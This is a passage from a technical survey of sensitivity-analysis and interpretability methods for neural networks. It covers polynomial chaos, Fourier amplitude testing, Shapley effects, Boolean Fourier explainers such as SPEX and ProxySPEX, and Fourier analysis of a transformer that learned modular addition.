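At the average input, the output has zero slope in $X_2$ and $X_3$, but at (0, 2, 2) its slope in each is steeper than in $X_1$. Averaging the slopes over the input distribution also gives zero for $X_2$ and $X_3$, because positive and negative values cancel. Averaging the squared slopes gives 16, 9 and 9 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, which equal the variances in the numerators of their total indices.

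Sudret and Mai (2014) show how to compute such *derivative-based global sensitivity measures* directly from a PCE. For standard normal inputs, the mean squared slope in $x_i$ is $\sum_\alpha \alpha_i w_\alpha^2$. This sum weights each squared coefficient by its degree in $x_i$, whereas the total index weights them equally, so the two agree only if the function is linear in each input. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, the ripple $0.1\sin(50x)$ adds only 0.005 to the variance but 12.5 to the mean squared slope.

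### Fourier amplitude sensitivity testing

Sines and cosines can replace the polynomials. Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, trace variance-based sensitivity analysis to work by Cukier and colleagues in the early 1970s, which Sobol later generalized. In Cukier's method, *Fourier amplitude sensitivity testing* (FAST), the analyst makes each input oscillate at its own frequency, then measures how much the output varies at each frequency.

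In the running example, let $X_i=\sqrt2\,\sin(\omega_i s)$, with $s$ running from 0 to $2\pi$. Each input still has mean 0 and variance 1, although it no longer follows a normal distribution. (In practice, analysts distort the sine wave until each input has the distribution they want.) With frequencies 11, 21 and 29, the output is

$$4\sqrt2\,\sin 11s\;-\;3\cos 8s\;+\;3\cos 50s,$$

because multiplying two sines produces waves at the difference and the sum of their frequencies. A wave of amplitude $A$ has variance $A^2/2$, so there is a variance of 16 at frequency 11 and of 4.5 at each of 8 and 50. These are the same 64% and 36% as before, with nothing at 21 or 29. If an input has a nonlinear effect of its own, part of that effect appears at multiples of its frequency, so the first-order index adds those up too.

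The frequencies must not collide. If $X_3$ oscillated at 32 instead of 29, the difference $32-21$ would equal 11, the frequency of $X_1$. The variance at that frequency would rise to 20.5, and the analyst would attribute 82% of the output variance to $X_1$. When there are many inputs, avoiding such collisions requires higher frequencies and therefore more queries.

### Image classifiers

Pixels are difficult inputs for polynomial chaos because an image has thousands of them and neighboring ones are correlated. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, instead used a few controlled changes to one image as the inputs. They fine-tuned ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, to recognize welding defects. Then they varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of a single picture and queried the network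 1,000 times. Their degree-4 expansion had 35 coefficients and a relative error of 0.057. They fitted it to the log-odds of a class because a polynomial fitted to the probability itself could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness alone for 17% and rotation alone for 11%. Interactions accounted for the other 35% of the variance, including 16% from the largest, between brightness and tilt. (The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an influence of 3% each, but in its table 3% is their joint effect.) Tilt's total index, which includes its interactions, is 69%.

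Bahr and colleagues also tested a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories, using 100 new photographs taken at different angles and light levels. Here the interaction between rotation and brightness was the largest part, at 40%, followed by rotation alone at 37% and brightness alone at 23%. Testing rotation and brightness separately would have missed the interaction.

These shares depend on the ranges the researchers chose. In the welding test, the brightness factor ran from 0, which makes the picture black, to 2. Some of the 17% may come from pictures darker than any a factory camera would produce. The welding results are also for a single picture, and another might give a different ranking.

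### Deep polynomial chaos expansion

A standard PCE becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. *Polynomial chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis* (2009) puts the limit at around 10 to 20 inputs, even for smooth outputs, and reports that non-smooth outputs cause trouble even with few inputs. ReLU networks may therefore be difficult to approximate this way, because their outputs have kinks.

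The deep polynomial chaos expansion (DeepPCE) of Exenberger and colleagues raises the limit because nobody has to write out the individual terms. In their experiments, the first layer holds small expansions in one input each, and later layers multiply and add them. Two factors may be multiplied only if they have no inputs in common. With independent inputs, the average of such a product is the product of the averages. For example,

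$$\big(a_0+a_1\psi_1(x_1)\big)\big(b_0+b_1\psi_1(x_2)\big)$$

has mean $a_0b_0$ and mean square $(a_0^2+a_1^2)(b_0^2+b_1^2)$, and neither requires multiplying out the brackets. With 100 inputs and polynomials up to degree 6 in each, the full expansion could have $7^{100}$ terms. To get the mean, one sets all the non-constant coefficients in the first layer to zero and runs the model once. Similar passes give the variance and the Sobol indices.

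Exenberger and colleagues tested the indices on the Sobol G* function, a product of 100 factors with one uniform input each, whose true indices can be calculated from its formula. The function is demanding because inputs acting alone account for only 54% of the variance, and the most important one accounts for less than 6%. They trained a DeepPCE, three classical expansions and a multilayer perceptron with 10,000 samples. The DeepPCE came closest to the true indices, and the classical expansions tended to underestimate the variances. The perceptron did worst, especially on first-order indices. Estimating its indices by Monte Carlo, with $10^8$ samples per input, took hours, while the DeepPCE took less than a second.

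With that many samples, sampling error should be small, so most of the perceptron's error probably came from a poor fit to the function. The DeepPCE's indices have no sampling error, but they too describe the fitted model. On another benchmark with only low-order interactions, the perceptron's indices were about as accurate as the others.

The DeepPCE is also hard to train with many inputs. On a third function, its errors at 100 inputs were at least six times smaller than those of the sparse expansions, but at 750 inputs, seven of its ten runs fitted worse than the one sparse expansion that did not run out of memory. With more than 750 inputs, only the DeepPCE would run. All of these models were trained on the benchmark functions. An analyst could train a DeepPCE on a network's outputs instead, but Exenberger and colleagues did not try this.

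### Generative flow networks

In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive trained networks are to the reward they were trained on. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object step by step, for instance by choosing the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. The reward often comes from another model trained on limited data. The researchers trained dozens of GFlowNets on different versions of the reward and summarized the differences between versions in a few principal components. Their polynomial chaos expansion maps these components to the probabilities of the GFlowNet's choices at each step.

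They compared it with a neural surrogate and a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. One task was to choose reaction conditions, and the other was to propose causal links among 11 signaling proteins:

| Surrogate | Mean error, reactions | Fitting time | Mean error, proteins | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 0.153 | 0.006 s | 0.016 | 0.026 s |
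| Neural network | 0.041 | 0.337 s | 0.018 | 0.687 s |
| Gaussian process | 0.027 | 2.05 s | 0.017 | 36.6 s |

The PCE was about 340 times faster to fit than the Gaussian process on the reactions and 1,400 times faster on the proteins. Drawing 10,000 samples from it was 15 times faster on the reactions and 35 times faster on the proteins. The PCE, the Gaussian process and the neural surrogate were about equally accurate on the proteins, but on the reactions the PCE's error was nearly four times that of the neural surrogate.

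The likely reason is that the reaction PCE had 56 coefficients but was fitted to only 50 GFlowNets. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues expect an ensemble of 60 to make the PCE competitive. But their bound on the squared error of the coefficients is proportional to $P/(L-P)$ for $P$ coefficients and $L$ networks, and at $L=60$ it still allows 14 times the noise variance.

For most of the protein links, a single reward component had a total index above 0.9. For the link from PKA to Erk, the two components had total indices of 0.945 and 0.670. With only two inputs, the totals sum to 1 plus the interaction's share of the variance, so the interaction accounts for about 61% of the variance here. This conflicts with the paper's general statement that the totals sum to about 1 and interactions are negligible.

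The formula also gives only approximate indices for the reactions. The reward components were uncorrelated but failed a test of normality, so the Hermite polynomials were not quite orthonormal.

### Structured neural chaos

Corona Guevara and Hu replace the polynomials with small neural networks but still separate single-input effects from interactions. Their method handles outputs that vary over space or time, such as the deflection along a beam. The surrogate is a sum of terms $\Phi(x)\Psi(\xi)$, where $x$ is the position or time and $\xi$ stands for one or two of the random inputs. The algorithm fits each new term to the error left by the earlier ones and drops the term if it reduces that error too little. Because the functions $\Psi$ are orthonormal, the variance at $x$ is the sum of the squares $\Phi(x)^2$, and each input's Sobol index is a function of $x$ that can be plotted as a curve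 or a map.

On five differential equations with 2 to 13 random inputs, the surrogate's sensitivity indices differed from Monte Carlo estimates by 0.06% to 1.1%. For the equation with 13 inputs, which describes heat conduction, Monte Carlo took 431,000 seconds (five days). Training the surrogate took 51 minutes, and reading the indices off it took two milliseconds. Including training, the surrogate was about 140 times faster, not counting the time to run the 8,192 simulations that supplied the training data. For a beam with seven random inputs, training alone took about a third as long as Monte Carlo.

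On the beam, Corona Guevara and Hu also fitted an ordinary PCE of degree 7. It matched the mean and variance about as well as their method, but its Sobol indices were noticeably inaccurate near the ends, where the beam hardly moves and each index is one tiny variance divided by another. A higher degree gave unstable results, since degree 7 already had more coefficients (6,435) than there were simulations (4,096). They did not test a sparse PCE, the usual remedy.

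When they set their own method to drop terms too readily, it overestimated the first input's index, because dropping those terms lowered the total variance. Using a linear surrogate to attribute 100% of the variance to $X_1$ is the same error.

### Correlated inputs

All these indices assume independent inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that there is no unique way to divide the variance among correlated inputs. Exenberger and colleagues had this problem with two physics data sets whose inputs were grids of 4,096 correlated values. The DeepPCE predicted the outputs well, but its coefficients no longer gave Sobol indices.

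Consider $f=X_1+X_2$, where both inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of $f$ is 3.6. Knowing $X_1$ also makes it possible to predict much of $X_2$, so it removes 90% of the variance on average. This percentage is the first-order index of $X_1$. The index of $X_2$ is the same, so the two add up to 180%. The total index of an input is the share of variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known. Here it is only 10% for each input. Each input would then contribute 90% alone but 10% in total, so the indices cannot be read as a division of the variance.

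*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) reviews the proposed remedies. One is to group correlated inputs and compute a single index for the group, but this doesn't separate the effects of its members. Another is to transform the inputs into independent variables. In the example, the analyst could keep $X_1$ and replace $X_2$ with the part that $X_1$ does not predict. $X_1$ then receives 90% and the remainder of $X_2$ receives 10%, but if the analyst keeps $X_2$ instead, it receives 90% and the remainder of $X_1$ receives 10%. Other researchers have generalized the variance decomposition, but the resulting indices can be negative.

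*Shapley effects* average each input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs, using the same game-theory rule as SHAP. They are never negative and always add up to 100%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) interprets them as the average percentage of variance each input explains. In the example, each input gets 50%.

This is less helpful for explaining a network. Suppose the network computes $f=X_1$ and ignores $X_2$. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, $X_2$ still has a Shapley effect of 32%, because it carries information about $X_1$. Iooss and Prieur note that two inputs that determine each other exactly always have equal Shapley effects. Shapley effects therefore measure how informative each input is about the output in a given population, even if the network doesn't use that input.

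An analyst who wants to know which inputs the network uses can draw them independently, even though they are correlated in the data. The decomposition is then unique, and an input the network ignores gets a sensitivity of exactly zero. But many of the queries will be unrealistic, such as a five-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms, and training does little to determine how a network responds to those.

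## Boolean Fourier expansions of a model's response to masked inputs

Words are awkward inputs for a polynomial because they have no numerical value and because drawing the words of a review independently produces gibberish. An analyst can instead blank out some of the words and record how the output changes. Each word then becomes an input with two states, kept or blanked. The analyst can choose these states independently, so an orthonormal basis is available again.

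### The response to masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore $2^6 = 64$ masks. Let $S$ be the set of words that a mask keeps, and let $f(S)$ be the model's output when a placeholder replaces the other words. For a sentiment classifier, $f(S)$ can be the raw score for "positive". Masking only "never" changes the classification from positive to negative. A model that generates text has no such score, so researchers use the log-probability of its original answer given the masked input.

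If all masks are equally likely, the parity functions $\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S\cap T|}$ form an orthonormal basis. There is one for each group of words $T$. It equals 1 if the mask keeps an even number of the words in $T$, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The expansion and its coefficients are

$$f(S)=\sum_{T} F(T)\,\chi_T(S),\qquad F(T)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_S \chi_T(S)\,f(S),$$

where $n$ is the number of words. The numbers $F(T)$ are the *Boolean Fourier coefficients*. As before, the constant term, $F(\varnothing)$, is the average output, and the squares of the others add up to the variance. An exact match at every mask can require all $2^n$ terms, or $2^{100}$ for a hundred words.

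A word's own parity function is −1 when the word is kept, so a word that raises the output has a negative coefficient. Some descriptions, including part of the SPEX paper, let $S$ list the blanked words instead. This convention reverses the sign of $F(T)$ for every group $T$ with an odd number of words and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

### AND, OR and XOR

Three functions of a mask over two words show what the coefficients mean. AND returns 1 only if the mask keeps both words, OR returns 1 if it keeps at least one, and XOR returns 1 if it keeps exactly one.

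| Function | $F(\varnothing)$ | $F(\{1\})$ | $F(\{2\})$ | $F(\{1,2\})$ | Variance due to separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 2/3 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

AND has a variance of $\frac{3}{16}$, and each of its three nonconstant coefficients contributes $\frac{1}{16}$. An additive surrogate captures the two single-word terms, so its $R^2$ is two thirds, although neither word has an effect without the other. For XOR, the additive surrogate is a constant with an $R^2$ of 0, even though switching either word always changes the output.

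The pair's coefficient is positive for AND, where two words add more to the output together than separately, and negative for OR, where they are redundant. A double negative can resemble XOR, since "never" and "fails" may each make a sentence negative alone but cancel out together. In Kang and colleagues' example, methods that score words one at a time assigned positive sentiment to both words, whereas SPEX identified the pair.

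### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The *Banzhaf value* of a word is the average change in the output from keeping it, with all masks of the other words equally likely. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, instead averages over the orders of adding the words, as Shapley effects do. Both follow directly from the coefficients:

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i=-2F(\{i\}),\qquad \text{Shapley}_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

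For an AND of three words, $F(T)$ is $-\frac18$ when $T$ has one or three words. Each word's Banzhaf value is $\frac14$, because a word changes the output only if the mask keeps the other two. Each word's Shapley value is $2\left(\frac18+\frac1{24}\right)=\frac13$. The three Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the full and blank texts.

Neither formula includes the coefficient of a pair, so AND and OR have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values, $\frac12$ for each word, though their interactions have opposite signs. For XOR, all the values are 0. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain this in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split $f$ into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign, and prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Their estimator, OddSHAP, therefore fits only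 terms with an odd number of inputs. With 10,000 queries, adding about 1,000 interaction terms cut the squared error of the Shapley values by a factor of at least 6, and by a factor of 62 in one case.

To measure an interaction directly, one can use the Banzhaf interaction index, $(-2)^{|T|}F(T)$. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, print $-2F(T)$ for every group size in a conversion table, which is correct only for single inputs.)

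### The Möbius basis and noise

Parities are hard to picture, and a reader might prefer to write $f$ as a sum of ANDs. This is the *Möbius basis*. Its term for $T$ is active only if the mask keeps every word in $T$, so

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} I(T),\qquad I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}F(R).$$

An AND of ten words takes one term in this basis and 1,024 in the Fourier basis, so a function can be sparse in one basis but not the other.

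The drawback of $I(T)$ is that it amplifies noise, because it adds and subtracts $2^{|T|}$ outputs without averaging them. If every output contains an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in $I(T)$ has standard deviation $2^{|T|/2}\sigma$, or $5.7\sigma$ for a group of five. A Fourier coefficient averages all $2^n$ outputs, so its error has standard deviation $\sigma/2^{n/2}$, or $\sigma/32$ for ten words. Part of this gap is due to scale, because a five-word AND of height 1 has a Möbius coefficient of 1 but Fourier coefficients of $\frac1{32}$. Relative to the signal, the Fourier coefficients are still 5.7 times more precise in this example.

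A network's output is deterministic, but the many small coefficients that a sparse surrogate leaves out act like noise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search algorithm based on the Möbius basis failed in practice for this reason. SPEX searches in the Fourier basis and can convert the result to ANDs afterwards. The factor $(-2)^{|T|}$ also magnifies errors in that conversion, so converted interactions among many words are less reliable than the Fourier coefficients used to compute them.

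The choice of basis can also affect regression. Parities and ANDs up to a given degree can express the same functions, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, so unpenalized least squares gives the same surrogate with either. The LASSO, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, does depend on the basis. Kang and colleagues found that it usually gave a more faithful surrogate with parities than with ANDs.

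### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words. If only a few of these groups have large Fourier coefficients, SPEX (short for "Spectral Explainer") finds them without checking every group.

Suppose a text has three words, the unknown function is $f = 2 - 3\chi_{\{1,3\}}$, and we query it with only two masks, the empty one and $\{1,2\}$. The outputs are −1 and 5. Their average, 2, is the sum of the coefficients of $\varnothing$, $\{3\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, because each of these groups has the same parity on both masks. Half the difference between the first output and the second, −3, is the sum of the other four coefficients. The eight coefficients therefore fall into two bins, and we learn only the total of each bin. This is *aliasing*, which also causes errors in Fourier amplitude sensitivity testing when two frequencies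 collide. SPEX uses aliasing deliberately. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them, and the total of a bin with one large coefficient is close to that coefficient.

The next task is to find out which group the −3 belongs to. Switching one word in both masks, from blanked to kept or the reverse, multiplies $F(T)$ by −1 if $T$ contains the word and does nothing otherwise:

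| Word switched | Masks | Outputs | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $\varnothing$, $\{1,2\}$ | −1, 5 | −3 |
| 1 | $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ | 5, −1 | 3 |
| 2 | $\{2\}$, $\{1\}$ | −1, 5 | −3 |
| 3 | $\{3\}$, $\{1,2,3\}$ | 5, −1 | 3 |

The sign changes for words 1 and 3, so the group is $\{1,3\}$ and its coefficient is −3. Kang and colleagues call these switches *shifts*.

In practice SPEX builds 256 masks from random combinations, which give 256 bins. It switches whole sets of words at once, because switching one word at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 words. Each sign then shows whether $T$ contains an odd or an even number of the switched words. The BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, determines which sets to switch. With 40 sets, the signs identify any group of up to five words.

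Some signs will be wrong, because small coefficients share the bin. The code can correct these errors as long as the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the group is at most five, so it can correct up to three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX recovers some further cases by also trying to decode with the least certain signs flipped.

Two large coefficients may still land in the same bin. SPEX sorts the coefficients three times, with different random masks, so that a coefficient that collides in one sorting is likely to be alone in another. After identifying a coefficient, the algorithm subtracts it from its bin in all three sortings. A bin that held two large coefficients then holds only one, which the algorithm can identify. It repeats these steps, a form of *message passing*, until it finds no new coefficients.

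For an input with 93 to 215 parts, SPEX uses 3 sortings × 256 masks × 41 versions (the original and 40 shifts), or 31,488 queries. Butler and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 for 100 features. The number grows slowly with input length, reaching 43,008 for inputs with 974 to 1,992 parts. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel.

### How well the surrogates fit

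Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small classifier, DistilBERT, judged movie reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from two collections, DROP and HotpotQA. The maskable parts were words in the first two tasks and sentences in HotpotQA. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 new random masks for each text and averaged the results:

| Task | Parts per text | Coefficients in the surrogate | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, best additive fit |
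|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions improve the fit in every row, but the surrogate still leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained on the longer question-answering texts. SHAP values, used as an additive surrogate, did far worse, with an $R^2$ of −17 on the longest reviews. They divide up the difference between two outputs, and their definition doesn't require them to predict the model's other outputs.

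A surrogate with 82 terms for a review of over 1,000 words leaves out most of the words. Those words may still affect the model's output, because SPEX reports only coefficients that stand out from the noise in their bins. The surrogate is sparse by construction, so its sparsity is evidence about the model only to the extent that $R^2$ is high.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the missing variance may lie in larger groups. Fumagalli and colleagues ran SPEX with a budget of 100,000 queries on eight models, two of them neural networks (DistilBERT on 14 words and an image classifier on 16 patches), and added up the squared coefficients by group size. Groups of more than five inputs had a substantial share of the total in both neural networks but almost none in the tree-based models. A competing Shapley estimator that assumes no interactions among five or more inputs had squared errors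 35 to 40 times those of OddSHAP on the two networks, but did better than OddSHAP on several tree models. These results weaken the premise that a network's response to masks is sparse and low-degree, although there are theoretical reasons to expect a preference for low degree.

Kang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the text interact. In one HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer, and the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly those three. They also tested a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley rolls away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", which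 suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

For a smaller Llama model, which got the same puzzle right only 11.8% of the time, the surrogate had negative coefficients on many words of an irrelevant last sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8%. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking interaction because it confirms on the model itself that the sentence lowered accuracy, as the surrogate's coefficients had indicated.

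### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it tend to have large coefficients too.

Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. They ran SPEX until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9 and listed the groups with the largest coefficients. For each group on the list, they calculated what percentage of the groups formed by leaving out one member were also on the list. The average was consistently above 80%. For example, if the list is $\varnothing$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, the first three groups score 100% and $\{1,3\}$ scores 50% because $\{3\}$ is missing, so the average is 87.5%.

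The measure is somewhat generous because single words nearly always score 100%. Removing the word from a single-word group leaves $\varnothing$, whose coefficient is the average output and usually among the largest. A stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, fell as the list grew longer but remained high.

ProxySPEX first queries the model with random masks, then fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. A decision tree predicts from a series of yes-or-no tests, here of the form "does the mask keep word 5?", and boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they test one word at a time. If word 1 matters by itself, a tree tests for it first, and later tests can then capture an effect that word 3 has only when word 1 is present.

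The trees are themselves a surrogate, but with hundreds or thousands of them nobody can read it. Their Fourier coefficients can be computed exactly, without further queries. Suppose a tree first asks about word $i$, and let $L$ and $R$ be the expansions of the branches for "blanked" and "kept". Then

$$f=\frac{L+R}2+\chi_{\{i\}}\,\frac{L-R}2 .$$

For the AND of two words, $L=0$ and $R=\frac12-\frac12\chi_{\{2\}}$. The formula gives $\frac14-\frac14\chi_{\{1\}}-\frac14\chi_{\{2\}}+\frac14\chi_{\{1,2\}}$, which matches the table above. The algorithm applies the formula from the leaves of each tree up to the root, then adds the results for all the trees.

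ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the fit of the full set on both reviews and captioned images. As an optional last step, it refits these coefficients to the recorded outputs.

In tests on inputs with 60 to 512 parts, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same fidelity. Its $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than an additive LASSO fit's, and the gap widened with more queries because the additive fit stopped improving. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster than SPEX on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP, a larger model that compares images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

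The saving depends on the hierarchy. In an XOR of two words, knowing the state of one word does not change the average output, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either word first. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do poorly on a synthetic function made of ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones. SPEX does not rely on subgroups in this way. Because the trees favor hierarchical patterns, such a pattern in ProxySPEX's output is weak evidence that the model is hierarchical.

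### Training images and attention heads

A mask can select training data instead of words. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each mask selects half of these images, and $f(S)$ measures how clearly the output of a network trained on that half favors the correct class for one particular test image. Each new query would require training a network, so they reused 300,000 networks from earlier research.

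Butler and colleagues examined 60 test images. Some training images were redundant, with a joint contribution smaller than the sum of their separate ones, and these often looked nearly identical. Others had a joint contribution larger than that sum, sometimes because they combined different features of the object. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding the second kind is a heuristic. For a test image of a frog, it returned bird photographs that were in fact redundant. They show the images but report no $R^2$ for these surrogates.

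The other study, by Butler and colleagues, masked attention heads, the individual units within each attention layer of a language model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They chose the first three layers, the middle three and the last three, with 96 heads in each group. A mask set the outputs of some heads to zero, and $f(S)$ was the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. After evaluating 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours, they used the surrogate to decide which heads to remove.

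They then tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. At every pruning level, ProxySPEX's selections gave higher accuracy than those of an additive surrogate or the best of 5,000 random selections. With so few questions, a gap of a few percentage points amounts to only a handful of answers, but the result held in all three groups of layers. In the surrogate, interactions also accounted for more of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

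### The objection to masking

Models rarely see text with half its words blanked during training, so their response to it may reveal little about how they read ordinary text. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a similar problem with images. Their classifier correctly detected a brain tumor in a scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumor visible. They call such a systematic shift in predictions *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs.

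The bias enters the surrogate as ordinary coefficients. Suppose that blanking any patch of a scan lowers the tumor score by 0.1, whatever the patch shows. Every patch, including empty background, then gets a coefficient of −0.05 and a Banzhaf value of 0.1. The surrogate correctly describes the model's response to masks and may have a high $R^2$, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the content of the background raises the tumor score.

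Almost all uniformly random masks of a long input keep about half of it. For a 400-word review, that means between 170 and 230 words. $R^2$ therefore measures accuracy almost entirely on such masks, and a high value does not show that the surrogate is accurate near the complete text, which is the case people want explained. The removal tests in both papers partly address this. The researchers used each surrogate to choose a few parts of a complete input whose removal should change the output most, and then removed only those parts. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing those of the additive fit.

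One reply to the objection is that networks in practical use often meet partly hidden objects and learn to handle them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) argues from this that a model's confidence should stay fairly stable under masking, one of three conditions that together guarantee sparse AND interactions. The argument is plausible for photographs of everyday objects but less convincing for text with placeholders, and the tumor classifier is a counterexample.

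Another remedy is to fill the gaps with realistic content, or to average over possible replacements. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) works out the averaging approach for features with any finite number of values. It expands the model over the feature values themselves, in a basis that is orthonormal under their distribution. To explain one prediction, it divides each term's value at that input equally among the features in the term. For the earlier example $4X_1-3X_2X_3$ at the input (1, 2, 2), this gives 4 to $X_1$ and −6 each to $X_2$ and $X_3$. The method needs no blanks, but it requires independent features, so correlated features lead to unrealistic combinations again.

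Morales also bounds the error in a SHAP value when the surrogate leaves out some terms. The bound is the surrogate's root-mean-square error multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of omitted terms. For a sparse surrogate with 100 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, the factor is around $10^{13}$, which makes the bound useless in practice.

Developers can also retrain the model on masked inputs or change its architecture to handle them properly. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It replaces the list of class scores $z$ with $Wz+b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the complete inputs as closely as possible. In tests on medical images, medical exam questions and patient tables, MCal reduced the bias and often matched or outperformed methods that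 need more computation. On the brain scans, it also improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

A single correction of this kind only mixes the coefficients of a Fourier surrogate of the class scores across classes and shifts the constant, because the expansion is linear. It cannot add an interaction that is absent from every class score. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of parts blanked, which can also remove a bias that grows with the amount of blanking. In both cases, however, the surrogate describes the corrected model, just as NN2Poly describes a network retrained under weight limits.

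How unnatural a mask is depends on what it removes. The CIFAR-10 study removes whole images from the training set, and a network trained on half the images is still an ordinary network. Removing whole documents from a collection that a model consults also leaves normal text, provided no placeholder marks the gap.

Even with these remedies, each surrogate describes the model's behavior on only one example. A word's coefficient applies only to the review it was computed for, and each new text requires thousands more queries. General claims about a model therefore require surrogates for many examples and a way to compare them.

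Sanchez and Yu (2026) criticize SPEX in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, although Yu helped develop it. They grade methods on five levels of evidence and rate SPEX "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on the other two, which concern shared understanding among users and confirmation by new experiments. They argue that interactions among several words remain hard for researchers to interpret and that tests cover only a handful of data sets. They also object that the human annotations for HotpotQA are a flat list, which does not show how the marked items combine. As a result, a surrogate with no interactions would get full marks on the score based on that list if its ten strongest terms were all single marked sentences.

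For comparison, Sanchez and Yu give their highest rating for experimental confirmation to an older method from Yu's group, based on random forests. It identified five genes and gene pairs as possible influences on an inherited heart disease, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them.

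## Fourier analysis of a network's internal computation

A Boolean Fourier surrogate describes how a model responds to masks but not how it computes the response. Fourier analysis has revealed the computation itself in one well-studied case, modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and return the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They took Fourier transforms of the weights, activations and outputs, and found that the network represents the numbers as angles and adds the angles.

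### Addition by rotation

The main network has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer with 512 hidden units. It receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4. For each number from 0 to 112, the network learns a list of 128 values, called the number's *embedding*. The first values of these lists, taken in order from 0 to 112, form a sequence that a Fourier transform writes as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the 113 numbers. There are 56 distinct frequencies, but after training only six had a noticeable size in the embeddings. The later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

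With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding supplies $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and likewise for $b$. The attention and MLP layers combine them into

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

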